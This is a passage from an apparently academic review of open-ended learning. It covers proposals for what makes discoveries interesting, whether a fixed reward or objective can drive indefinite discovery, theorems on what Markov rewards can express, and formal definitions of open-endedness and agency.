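share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5).

For main results, the two AUROCs are 0.758 and 0.783. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each gives a share of 0.258/0.283, or 91%. The share is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named results. The shared weights favour theorems that differ from earlier ones and have a long proof relative to their statement, especially if the proof depends on a long chain of results from several areas.

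Giving each area of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, its own weights did not improve the predictions, but individual mathematicians had small, stable preferences. For about 500 authors, Gangloff examined which results they chose to state in the introductions of their papers, and estimated each author's preferences separately from two halves of their work. The two estimates agreed four to six times as closely as estimates from random sets of papers in the same field.

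The shared weights partly carried over to other communities. In Metamath, another library of computer-checked proofs, weights learnt from Mathlib predicted which theorems were on the list of 100 almost as well as weights learnt from Metamath itself, with AUROCs of 0.769 and 0.778. The Mathlib weights did worse than chance, at 0.416, on Metamath results whose names don't refer to a person, because most of these are elementary laws such as the commutative law.

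The features were much less useful in about 20,000 ordinary research papers. Features of the statement had an AUROC of only 0.529 for predicting which results authors would state in their introductions, compared with 0.669 for the language model. Features of the proof reached 0.626, but an informal proof leaves many of its dependencies unstated.

Weights learnt from earlier versions of Mathlib's lists also predicted which theorems curators would add later, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.85. The language model did slightly better. It might have memorised famous results, so Gangloff also tested it on papers posted after its release, and it did no worse.

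### How far these choices can guide an agent

Being singled out is only a proxy for being interesting. Gangloff acknowledges that a famous author's theorem may get more attention than an equally interesting one by somebody unknown, that a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach, and that researchers may cite a dull lemma because they need it. An interesting result in a little-read paper may get no attention. He argues that these distortions affect different kinds of selection, so a pattern that appears in every kind is unlikely to come from any one distortion. This is a reasonable defence against particular biases, but not against a bias that the whole community shares.

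Contributors to Mathlib have similar training and know many of the same famous theorems, so their agreement may reflect what they have learnt to value together, which Gangloff calls intersubjectivity. Agreement across several libraries makes an explanation specific to one community less likely, but everyone in the study is still a present-day human mathematician. Gangloff concedes that no such test could establish objectivity. This matters little for an agent meant to produce mathematics that people will appreciate, but it is a serious problem for a designer who wants a standard that holds for every possible learner.

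An exploring agent also faces choices that the study found much harder to predict, such as whether to keep a new definition. The early features predicted which definitions contributors would mark as important with an AUROC of only 0.609, and the language model scored 0.549. Later use was a better predictor, at 0.677. A definition's value seems to come from the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet when an agent proposes the definition.

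The other difficulty is choosing between close variants of a theorem, such as a special case or a slightly more general version. Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 theorems, kept the variants that another program could prove, and checked whether a judge ranked the original first. With trivial variants removed, the language model ranked the original first in 45% of cases, compared with 26% for a random choice. The features scored 62%, but their lead came from the text before the original theorem in its file, which led up to it. Without this clue, the features did only slightly better than chance, and this advantage did not carry over to new kinds of variant.

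This is a serious limitation, because OMNI is meant to stop an agent wasting time on minor variations. Recognising that "collect 7 wood" adds little to "collect wood" is much easier than choosing the best of six similar theorems.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what is useful for a person to learn next may not be useful for a machine, which knows different things and learns differently. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, they accept that OMNI has worked in practice, but doubt how far the approach will extend. A language model has no special insight into what it could learn next, and it may be unable to tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas people have never explored.

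OMNI partly addresses this objection by measuring the learning progress of the agent it trains. The language model only filters out tasks that seem pointless, so it doesn't need to know how fast the agent learns. But it could also filter out a task whose value people have not yet noticed, and multiplying that task's weight by 0.001 would leave the agent little chance of discovering the mistake. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a growing archive of discoveries could help the model judge tasks far beyond its human training data, but leave this for future research.

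Zhang and colleagues also propose updating the model with new human judgements as often as necessary, partly because they expect any model of what people find interesting to become unreliable once a system optimises against it. Updates would let people correct the model when an agent discovered something unexpected, but progress would then depend on human review, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber think a truly open-ended system must do without. The agent's objective would also change whenever people changed their minds in response to what it found.

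## Whether any fixed objective can be enough

An agent that maximises a formula keeps the same standard for ever, unlike a system that consults people. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that pursuing an ambitious objective is usually a bad way to reach it, and that discovery goes further without one. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a simple reward can lead an agent to develop all the abilities people associate with intelligence if its world is rich enough.

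### Stepping stones and Picbreeder

Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest goals, because the steps towards them look like progress, but the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't. Early electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed vacuum tubes weren't trying to build computers, and a patron who funded only better calculating machines would have had no reason to support their work. Since nobody can recognise such stepping stones beforehand, Stanley and Lehman recommend collecting interesting things and seeing where they lead.

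Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his colleagues built. Visitors picked the images they liked from a computer-generated set, the program produced altered copies, and the visitors picked again. They could publish their results for others to continue. Simple blobs gradually turned into recognisable butterflies, skulls and cars. Stanley bred one of the cars from another visitor's picture of an alien face. He had not planned to make a car, but the alien's eyes moved down the picture until they looked like wheels.

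In 2011 Woolley and Stanley tested whether a search with a fixed objective could reproduce images that visitors had already bred. They made each image the target of a new search, which kept the candidates that most resembled it. The searches largely failed, even though visitors had shown that the same kind of program could produce the images.

This is good evidence that resemblance to a distant goal can be a poor guide, as straight-line distance is in a maze, but a better measure of progress might have succeeded. The targets were also images that people had already found and admired, so Picbreeder shows that a crowd of users will find something good, which is easier than finding a particular thing. People also made every selection, and a visitor who keeps an alien face because it is striking is applying a standard, even if it is unwritten. Picbreeder therefore supports the use of human judgement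 at least as much as it supports searching without an objective.

### Whether novelty is one more objective

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search replaces the visitors with a single score for novelty, so it still maximises a general objective.

The original stepping-stone argument doesn't apply to novelty search. It concerns objectives that specify a target result, where the searcher has to guess which intermediate steps lead to it. Novelty search only compares each result with earlier ones, which are already recorded, so it doesn't need to guess.

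Pursuing novelty at every step can be a poor way to find new things in the long run. A pianist who practises scales for a year does little that is new, but can then improvise music that nobody has heard. A program that kept only the most unusual performances might discard the scales and keep someone hitting the keys with an elbow. Novelty search can avoid this only if the designer describes behaviour in a way that counts the benefits of practice as new.

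Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, makes a different objection, that someone must still decide in advance that the agent should explore above all else, and that this decision largely directs what the agent does. An animal that gave up a reliable way of feeding because it was no longer new might starve.

### Intelligence without a prior goal

Weinbaum and Veitas reject goals as the starting point for understanding intelligence. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition assumes an agent that is already separate from its surroundings and already has a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas object that giving an agent a goal means giving it a problem, and they argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when problems first take shape.

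They also consider giving the agent a universal goal that covers all others, and call the idea absurd because anything the agent did to achieve some of these goals would harm its chances of achieving the rest. This is a strong objection to trying to achieve everything. Maximising empowerment requires only that the agent stay able to achieve many things, but the objection still partly applies, since entering one of the four rooms closes off the others for the day.

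Weinbaum and Veitas draw their alternative from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who studied individuation, the process by which individual things come to exist. They give the example of two people arguing. While the two people disagree, their relationship can change in ways that neither can predict. One may persuade the other, or the argument may turn into a fight. If they reach an agreement, it becomes part of their relationship and affects how they deal with each other later, but some disagreements remain and can start the process again.

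Weinbaum and Veitas extend this to networks of any kind. Some elements happen to affect one another more than they affect the rest. If frequent interactions tend to become more frequent, these elements form a cluster with a boundary, and only then is there an agent with an environment. They think that making sense of the world begins before there is anyone for whom it makes sense, whereas biological accounts of meaning usually start with an organism that maintains itself. Their main example is evolution, because each organism looks like the solution to a problem that nobody had stated.

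The account points to something that goal-based definitions leave out, but gives a designer little to build or test. It attributes a limited form of intelligence to rivers, weather systems and even buildings. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that nobody can ever speak clearly about open-ended intelligence as they conceive it.

Weinbaum and Veitas's model does contain a fixed rule that makes frequent interactions more frequent. The rule is more like a law of physics than an objective, because nothing in the model maximises a quantity. But a network that only reinforced its existing interactions might still settle into a routine. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that most real individuals have "fluid identities", in which components gradually come and go until the whole has changed completely. This describes many living things well, but the rule alone doesn't guarantee that a network will change in this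 way.

### Why one simple reward might be enough

Silver and colleagues give two examples of how a simple reward can require varied abilities because the world is varied. One is a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The other is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which would need a similar range of abilities, including enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

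"Reward is enough" argues that the choice of reward may not matter much. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it might learn to recognise pebbles and find beaches. To collect more, it might study the tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone to make new pebbles, invent machines and eventually set up a company.

The best practical example for those who think a fixed objective can be enough is AlphaZero, a program that learnt Go with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 until the end of the game. Earlier programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learnt all three and found new openings, and the same method produced different abilities in chess. It learnt by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Few environments provide challenges that get harder as the agent improves,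 and all of AlphaZero's abilities served to win a board game.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it instead of giving specific evidence. The charge of vagueness has some force, because if an agent with a simple reward failed to develop an ability, a defender could always reply that its environment hadn't been rich enough. In the four rooms, for instance, an agent rewarded for helping the person would learn only to press one button.

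The disagreement with Stanley and Lehman is sharpest over goals that require a long detour. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to value a step that leads to reward much later, so the pebble collector could in principle learn the value of founding a company. But it first has to experience or predict that reward, and a search guided by reward may never reach that point. Collecting pebbles is a favourable case because many small improvements each bring in a few more. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how fast an agent would learn. They conjecture that learning will succeed in rich environments, but accept that it will fail in some artificial ones.

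If "Reward is enough" is right, the case for singling out a general objective is weaker, since a reward for collecting pebbles would produce much the same abilities as a reward for control or novelty. The paper rejects one general objective, minimising surprise, because a designer can't direct it towards many different goals. The choice of reward would still determine what the agent used its abilities for, just as a company that makes pebbles and a hospital may require many of the same skills but use them for different purposes.

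In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton criticise training in which people judge an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, because the agent then can't discover ideas that the judges underrate. They prefer grounded rewards, which depend on events or measurements in the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it.

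No single measurement will suit every purpose, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine several under a user's guidance. To help someone get fitter, the network might use their heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and change the combination if they were unhappy with the result. The reward would no longer be fixed, but the agent would still try to satisfy its user.

### What a single reward can express

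*Reward is enough* is about which abilities an agent will develop. The reward hypothesis is a separate claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify the conditions under which this hypothesis holds.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" starts with preferences over histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did. Because chance plays a part, it also includes preferences over gambles between histories. The reward hypothesis holds if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

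| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if they are equally good | Having no way to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order | Going as fast as possible within a limit on average risk |
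| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of death, however small, for a modest gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step | Wanting whichever pattern one hasn't seen yet |

When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

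u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. If r(t) is 1, γ(t) is 0.9 and the rest of the history is worth 10, the whole is worth 1 + 9 = 10. The reward is Markov, which means that it depends only on the latest step. With the first four axioms alone, a designer can still define a reward as the change in value that each new step brings, but this may depend on everything that happened before.

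Independence is more restrictive than it may seem. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. A moderate plan has a speed of 5 and a safety score of 0, while a reckless plan has a speed of 10 and a safety score of −1. The robot should choose the moderate plan because the reckless one breaks the safety limit.

Now suppose that whichever gamble the robot chooses, there is a 50% chance that it gets a careful plan instead, with a speed of 0 and a safety score of 1. The moderate gamble then averages 2.5 for speed and 0.5 for safety, while the reckless gamble averages 5 for speed and 0 for safety. Both are within the limit, so the robot should now prefer the reckless one, which is faster. No single reward can produce this reversal. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a goal with a constraint can't always be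 expressed as a single reward.

Abel and colleagues add in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function excludes incommensurable goals, which have no common measure. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), replying to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*, also dispute that a single number is sufficient. People who hold such views can reject the relevant axioms, so the theorem doesn't settle whether all human goals fit the hypothesis. It shows which axiom someone has to reject if they think their goals don't fit.

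### A task that no reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks. One example is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

A robot visits two rooms in turn, each with a red and a blue button. Its designer wants it to press a different colour in each room and doesn't care which comes first. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in the second. The robot has four plans:

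| Plan | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then blue | r₁ + b₂ | Yes |
| Blue, then red | b₁ + r₂ | Yes |
| Red, then red | r₁ + r₂ | No |
| Blue, then blue | b₁ + b₂ | No |

The rewards for the two acceptable plans add up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable plan is worth 10, the unacceptable plans also total 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more. The same reasoning applies to any values, so no choice of the four rewards makes both acceptable plans better than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the second reward doesn't change this, because it multiplies r₂ and b₂ by the same factor in every plan.

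The designer can let the robot remember by including in its state the colour it pressed in the first room. A reward of 1 for pressing the other colour in the second room is then enough. Alternatively, the designer could use two rewards, one that counts red presses and one that counts blue, and require each to reach at least 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of acceptable policies that don't involve chance, some collection of rewards picks out that set. Bowling and colleagues point out that such collections gain this flexibility by breaking at least one of the axioms.

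The same difficulty affects novelty. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each new pattern. Before it has seen anything, patterns A and B are worth 1 each, so the difference between them is 0. Once it has seen A, another A is worth 0 and B is still worth 1, so the difference is 1. Multiplying by a factor γ cannot turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1.

A Markov reward that depends only on the pattern in front of the agent therefore can't express even the simplest reward for novelty. To reward novelty, the state has to include the agent's memory, and the number of possible memories grows with the range of things the agent might encounter. Abel and colleagues warn that learning from whole histories becomes harder as the histories get longer. This doesn't rule out novelty as an objective, but it means that a theorem about what rewards can express in a small, fixed set of states has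 little bearing on an agent meant to keep learning indefinitely.

### Finding the reward

Even when a suitable reward exists, someone has to find it. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues starts from a full set of preferences. They describe an efficient procedure for turning these into a reward, but it can't supply preferences the designer doesn't have. A designer who wants an agent to make discoveries nobody has imagined can't rank those discoveries in advance.

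Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that takes the set of acceptable policies and either constructs a reward or reports that none exists. They tested it in a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The designer accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. With the constructed reward, the agent quickly learnt one of them. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour and slower learning. Abel and colleagues say they expected this advantage because the designer had already put so much knowledge into the list of acceptable policies.

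Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that a smaller share of the sets had a suitable reward when the policies within them were more varied. They caution that this trend may depend on the environments they used. If the trend holds more widely, it is a problem for a designer who would welcome many very different behaviours, because a reward that allows them all may also allow unwanted combinations.

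A further theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues conclude that designers need to know exactly which environment an agent will face. This counts against using one fixed list of rewards for every environment. It counts less against a general objective such as empowerment, which isn't tied to rewards chosen for a different environment, though an agent that maximises empowerment may still value the wrong things.

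### Rewards that change

If no fixed reward suits every situation, a designer could let the reward change. But every program follows rules, so some rule will still determine how the reward changes. Ringstrom, for example, rejects reward but has his agent maximise gains in empowerment. The important issue is how much such a rule restricts what the agent can come to value.

Bailey lets rewards change from one generation to the next in a simulated ecosystem. Round creatures called Ents eat plants, meet, reproduce and die. They learn from a reward that adds up seven terms:

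R = food × θ₁ + offspring × θ₂ + pain × θ₃ + four terms for things they can collect or exchange.

Each coefficient θ determines how much its term counts. An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward of each kind it should have received by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares the reward it has received with that expectation. If it has received more reward from food than expected, for instance, its offspring inherits a slightly higher coefficient for food and a higher expectation. If it has received less, both go down. The coefficient for pain never changes.

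Ents that starve early have few offspring, so the changes reflect the experience of those that survive and reproduce. Bailey compares the result to a majority vote. The program never calculates how successful a creature is, and no term rewards the survival of the population.

To test this, Bailey gave Ents an initial reward for picking up useless coins. He then raised the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to 107 or 150 over 10,000 simulated seconds, so that an Ent could spend all its time collecting them and neglect to eat or reproduce. In other experiments, the coins acted as vitamins or poisons, or were introduced to Ents that had never seen them. Without anyone adjusting their rewards, the populations stopped harmful activities that the original reward had encouraged, did more of the beneficial ones and responded appropriately to new objects.

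This is an advantage over a fixed reward, under which an agent can only find new ways to pursue the same aims. But the Ents can't invent a new kind of reward. They can value only what the formula's seven terms cover, and survival determines which of those values last. Even in the experiment with unfamiliar coins, the formula already had a term for the coins, with its coefficient set close to zero. Bailey acknowledges that a complete method would also have to discover new actions and reward them.

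### Societies without goals

*Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025), named after a Taoist idea of acting without forcing, proposes a society of generative agents that receive no external rewards. These agents are simulated characters whose behaviour comes from a language model. They have no assigned goals and follow their curiosity, while people live alongside them and tend their world like gardeners. Earlier simulations suggest that such agents can organise events together and find new uses for tools without external goals.

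These agents are goal-free only in the sense that nobody gives them a task. If their curiosity is a reward for surprise or learning, the designer has chosen a general objective, and the agents could have the same trouble with noise or trivial patterns as any other curious agent. Language models have also learnt from many descriptions of people holding parties and making tools, so a society of such agents may be repeating human habits. This makes its behaviour weak evidence that curiosity alone produces social life. The people who tend the agents also influence what develops by choosing which behaviours to encourage.

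### A growing set of building blocks

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* changes what counts as progress when no fixed objective is adequate. Momennejad and Raileanu think that collecting stepping stones isn't enough, because an agent may only replay an old skill when it meets a similar situation. They want the agent to break skills into parts that it can combine in new ways. In Minecraft, for example, an agent might learn to search for something, interact with it and check the result. In an underwater world, it could keep this sequence and replace walking with swimming.

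The framework describes an agent by a set P of primitives, which are basic concepts and operations, and a set C of ways to combine them. The agent's closure, L(P, C), contains everything the agent can build by repeatedly applying C to P. An open-ended agent has an infinite closure. On this view, something is interesting if it expands the closure, either as a new primitive that makes new combinations possible or as a new way to combine existing primitives.

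An infinite closure is easy to get. With the single primitive "place a block" and the single operation "do it again", an agent can build towers of every height. Momennejad and Raileanu therefore also require parsimony, meaning that the agent should look for the smallest set of primitives and operations that covers the relevant tasks. Otherwise it could keep adding specialised tricks that fail as soon as the world changes.

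To learn such a set, the agent would train a model to predict the next piece of a solution. The model minimises

−log P(next primitive and operation | the solution so far, the world),

so it does well when it gives a high probability to the piece that actually comes next. Further training would penalise it for using a complicated new skill where a combination of existing pieces would have worked. The agent could then invent variations of worlds it had already mastered and keep the primitives that remained useful across them.

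The proposal has no experimental results yet, and Momennejad and Raileanu leave open whether the training would require more or fewer resources than training a model to predict text. The proposal also keeps two fixed criteria, accurate prediction and a short description. These are close to Schmidhuber's compression progress, but they apply to methods of solving problems instead of to observations. They are less restrictive than Bailey's seven terms because the agent can add new primitives to its library.

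But Momennejad and Raileanu ask for a closure that is useful as well as infinite, and parsimony can't determine what is useful. A small set of primitives might generate endless proofs, wallpaper patterns or ways to help someone. The agent learns its primitives from successful solutions, so the people who choose the tasks and define success also influence which of these it learns to produce.

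## Whether meaningfulness can be defined formally

The proposals so far rely on people to decide which results are worth having, through the tasks, descriptions or ratings they choose. A formal definition of meaningfulness would remove that need. As a partial solution, several researchers have tried to define open-endedness in a way that excludes trivial results.

### New to an observer

In the simplest definition, from Sigaud and colleagues, an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, the process generates something new to that observer at some later time t′. The new things can be goals, skills, designs or anything else, and the observer can be a person or an algorithm that measures novelty.

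Such a process has to generate infinitely many different things. An agent that switches forever among the same ten policies doesn't qualify, even if it never stops adapting. But it is easy to generate infinitely many different things. Sigaud and colleagues mention an agent that counts to ever larger numbers, and another that aims for ever higher speeds without reaching its maximum, though they get closer and closer to it. If the maximum is 10 metres per second, the targets could be 9, 9.9, 9.99 and 9.999. An observer who compares exact numbers finds every target new, but one whose speedometer shows one decimal place sees nothing new after the third.

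One remedy they suggest is a more demanding observer, who counts only what is "interestingly new". Another is for the process to generate new kinds of goal as well, so that an agent might move on from speeds to heights and then to melodies. They concede that these new kinds could be trivial too. Either way, the observer still has to judge what is interesting.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues make the observer's role more precise by measuring how well the observer predicts. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as pictures or game strategies. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is.

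The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E is the average over chance. However much the observer has seen, some later artifact is always harder to predict from that knowledge than any given earlier one.

The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. It is learnable if seeing more of its artifacts always helps the observer predict those still to come.

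Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts has a loss of T − t on artifact T. After 3 artifacts, the loss is 7 on the tenth and 8 on the eleventh, so the sequence is novel. After 5 artifacts, the loss on the tenth falls to 5, so the sequence is also learnable. Losses like these could come from a course in which every lesson builds on the previous ones, or from the endless wallpaper designs described earlier.

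The definition excludes noise. Once the observer knows that all 16 patterns in the noise room are equally likely, the expected loss is the same for every future pattern, so later patterns are no harder to predict. In the sequence room, the loss falls to zero after one cycle and stays there. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels. It may keep surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable because past channels don't help to predict the next one.

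Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what the observer knows and can learn. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who could improve by studying them, so it was open-ended for those players. It would not be open-ended for someone who already knew perfect play, because they would find nothing new in its strategies, or for an average player, who would eventually be unable to learn from them.

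The observer's choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers and pays attention to the methods but not the fonts. The student's loss would measure errors in predicting the methods. A typographer's loss could measure errors in predicting the fonts instead, and the formulas would work equally well. The only restriction is that the observer must fix the loss without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent a more interesting sequence and call the system open-ended.

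In response to the charge of subjectivity, Hughes and colleagues say the definition is objective once someone has fixed the observer. They add that reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions all approach those of Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that favours short programs. This would settle disagreements about how predictable something is, but the student and the typographer could both predict perfectly well and still disagree about which features were worth predicting.

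Hughes and colleagues give human observers a special status because they want systems that produce things of value to people. But they acknowledge that directing an open-ended system towards any objective without ending its open-endedness is an unsolved problem. They warn that in a field as broad as mathematics or proteins, the system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins.

### Information that improves performance

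Zhu and Van Roy object that a process can be novel and learnable without helping an agent do anything better. Their own definition counts only information that the agent needs to earn a higher reward.

They apply it to bandits, which are environments where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and where no action changes what later actions do. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits.) The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is

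B(ρ) = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with an expected reward of at least ρ,

where θ is what the agent doesn't know about the environment and A is its action. It is the least information about the environment that the agent's choice must contain to earn that much on average.

In the help room, the agent gets a reward of 1 for helping the person, and each of four buttons is equally likely to be the right one. An agent that presses at random earns 0.25 on average, so a reward of 0.25 has a bit-equivalent of 0. Being right half the time takes about 0.21 bits, and being right every time takes 2 bits. If the reward depends only on helping, the 44 bits in the sequence room don't count because they are of no use in choosing a button, although an agent that maximised learning would have put them first.

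An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing at least in proportion to time. This definition rules out every bandit with a finite number of actions. Naming one of |A| actions takes at most log₂|A| bits, so no reward can have a higher bit-equivalent than that. The limit is 2 bits for four actions and about 10 bits for a thousand.

The limit holds even if the agent can learn far more than that. Suppose each of four buttons gives a fixed reward with infinitely many decimal places. The agent gets an infinite amount of information from a single press, but it needs at most 2 bits to choose the best button.

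Infinitely many buttons don't help if their rewards are unrelated. After T presses, the agent has tried at most T buttons, and Zhu and Van Roy prove that the average bit-equivalent cannot exceed log₂ T. This limit is only about 20 bits after a million presses, so the bit-equivalent grows too slowly to qualify.

Their example of an environment that does qualify is the "insatiable" bandit, which amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. At each step, the agent turns on any finite number of switches, and its reward is the sum of their values plus random noise. The values come from a bell curve with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% are positive. The agent loses an average of 1 for each switch it turns on without knowing anything about it. If it has identified the positive switches among the first 100, it can earn about 8.3 per step. If it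 has identified those among the first 1,000, it can earn about 83.

There is always more to gain from learning about further switches. An agent that considers only a fixed number M of them can't get beyond M bits, while one that considers them all at once turns on far too many. Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it increases the number it considers on a suitable schedule. A variant with limited rewards is also open-ended. In it, the agent receives either 0 or 1 at each step, and a higher total value makes a 1 more likely.

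The definition captures something important that novelty and learnability leave out, but it takes the reward as given. The switches serve only to earn the reward. If each switch printed a wallpaper pattern instead, and a formula gave the patterns the same hidden values, the environment would still meet the definition.

The definition also covers only bandits, and Zhu and Van Roy leave other environments for future work. This is a serious restriction, because an agent's actions in a bandit never open up new possibilities, as finding a key or building a tool would. One discovery can lead to another only by giving the agent information about values that were there from the start. The definition can't use novelty as its reward either, because novelty depends on what the agent has already seen.

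### Agency relative to a frame

An agent can't maximise agency until somebody has defined it, and there may be no single correct definition. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency always depends on a frame of reference. They take four conditions for agency, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and co-authors, and argue that each depends on a choice.

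| Condition for agency | Choice it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What belongs to the system | A person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include in the model | One model of a system may contain an agent and another may not |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° |
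| It adapts to pursue the goal | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

Goals cause the most difficulty. The broken thermostat behaves exactly as if its goal were to set the room to 20°, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to roll downhill. Similarly, if every outcome has a reward of 0, every way of behaving is equally good, so that reward is consistent with anything a system does. To find a meaningful goal, a researcher needs an additional principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether attributing a goal to the system helps to explain its behaviour.

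Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one. They argue persuasively that judging a system's agency requires choices, but less persuasively that these choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame, and physicists can convert exactly from one frame to another. Nobody has comparable rules for agency, but some choices may still predict a system's behaviour much better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible way to select a frame.

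Empowerment already requires some of these choices, because the designer picks the agent's actions and sensors. If the stick counts as part of the person, its reach is part of what the person can do; otherwise it is another object for the person to control.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a test based on how a system processes information. To have agency, a system must be able to transform the information it receives irreversibly, and this transformation must be able to change over time. Rounding numbers is irreversible, for example, but a device that always rounded the same way would fail the second requirement. The test could help rule out simple devices, but because it is only a necessary condition, passing it wouldn't show that a system is an agent, let alone that its goals are worth pursuing.

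A related claim is that agency isn't a natural kind, a category that exists independently of human interests. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that questions about personal identity are questions about other facts, such as the continuity of a person's memories and character. On this view, calling something an agent is likewise a convenient summary of how it makes decisions and acts. The summary works well for people but could mislead for systems very different from people.

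Critics reply that this relies on a high standard without stating it. The philosopher W. V. Quine allowed a category to count as a natural kind if it was useful in science. By that standard, agency could qualify as easily as many other concepts in biology, and a stricter standard might exclude those too. Another reply is that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that can move, sense its surroundings and handle things. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep using the concept. But a useful concept may still lack one precise quantity to maximise, since a system could gain control over its surroundings while becoming less able to change its own goals.

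### Where the judgement enters

Someone has to decide what matters before using any of these formulas. They do this by choosing the observer's standard of novelty, the loss, the reward or the frame, much as a researcher using novelty search does by choosing how to describe behaviour. Two people who choose differently can both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether a process is open-ended.

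A definition can reasonably require an input. Hughes and colleagues deliberately leave the observer unspecified so that their definition also covers evolution, which doesn't aim to produce anything for people. But the inputs are a problem for anyone who hopes a formula alone will determine what is worthwhile. A theory of meaning could help if it derived what matters to an agent from facts about the agent, without relying on anyone else's choice.

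### Meaning and survival

The enactive approach to cognitive science offers such a theory. It treats a mind as inseparable from a living body and that body's efforts to stay alive. *Life is precious because it is precarious* (Froese, 2017) argues that things have meaning for an individual because it can die. On this view, an individual's life matters to it because it has to keep working to stay alive and no other individual could replace it.

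A bacterium and an electronic sensor might each gain 1 bit of information by registering whether sugar is nearby. The bacterium needs the sugar to survive, whereas the sensor works just as well without it. Mutual information is the same in both cases because it measures only how one thing varies with another. On the enactive view, the sugar is good for the bacterium because of the bacterium's own needs, regardless of what an observer chooses to measure.

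This also suggests a way to find an agent's boundary. According to *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and co-authors require an agent to individuate itself, or establish itself as a separate thing. A bacterium does this partly by building and repairing its own membrane. Abel and colleagues could reply that researchers must still choose how to identify causes, goals and adaptation. But a self-made boundary is less arbitrary than one a programmer draws around part of a neural network.

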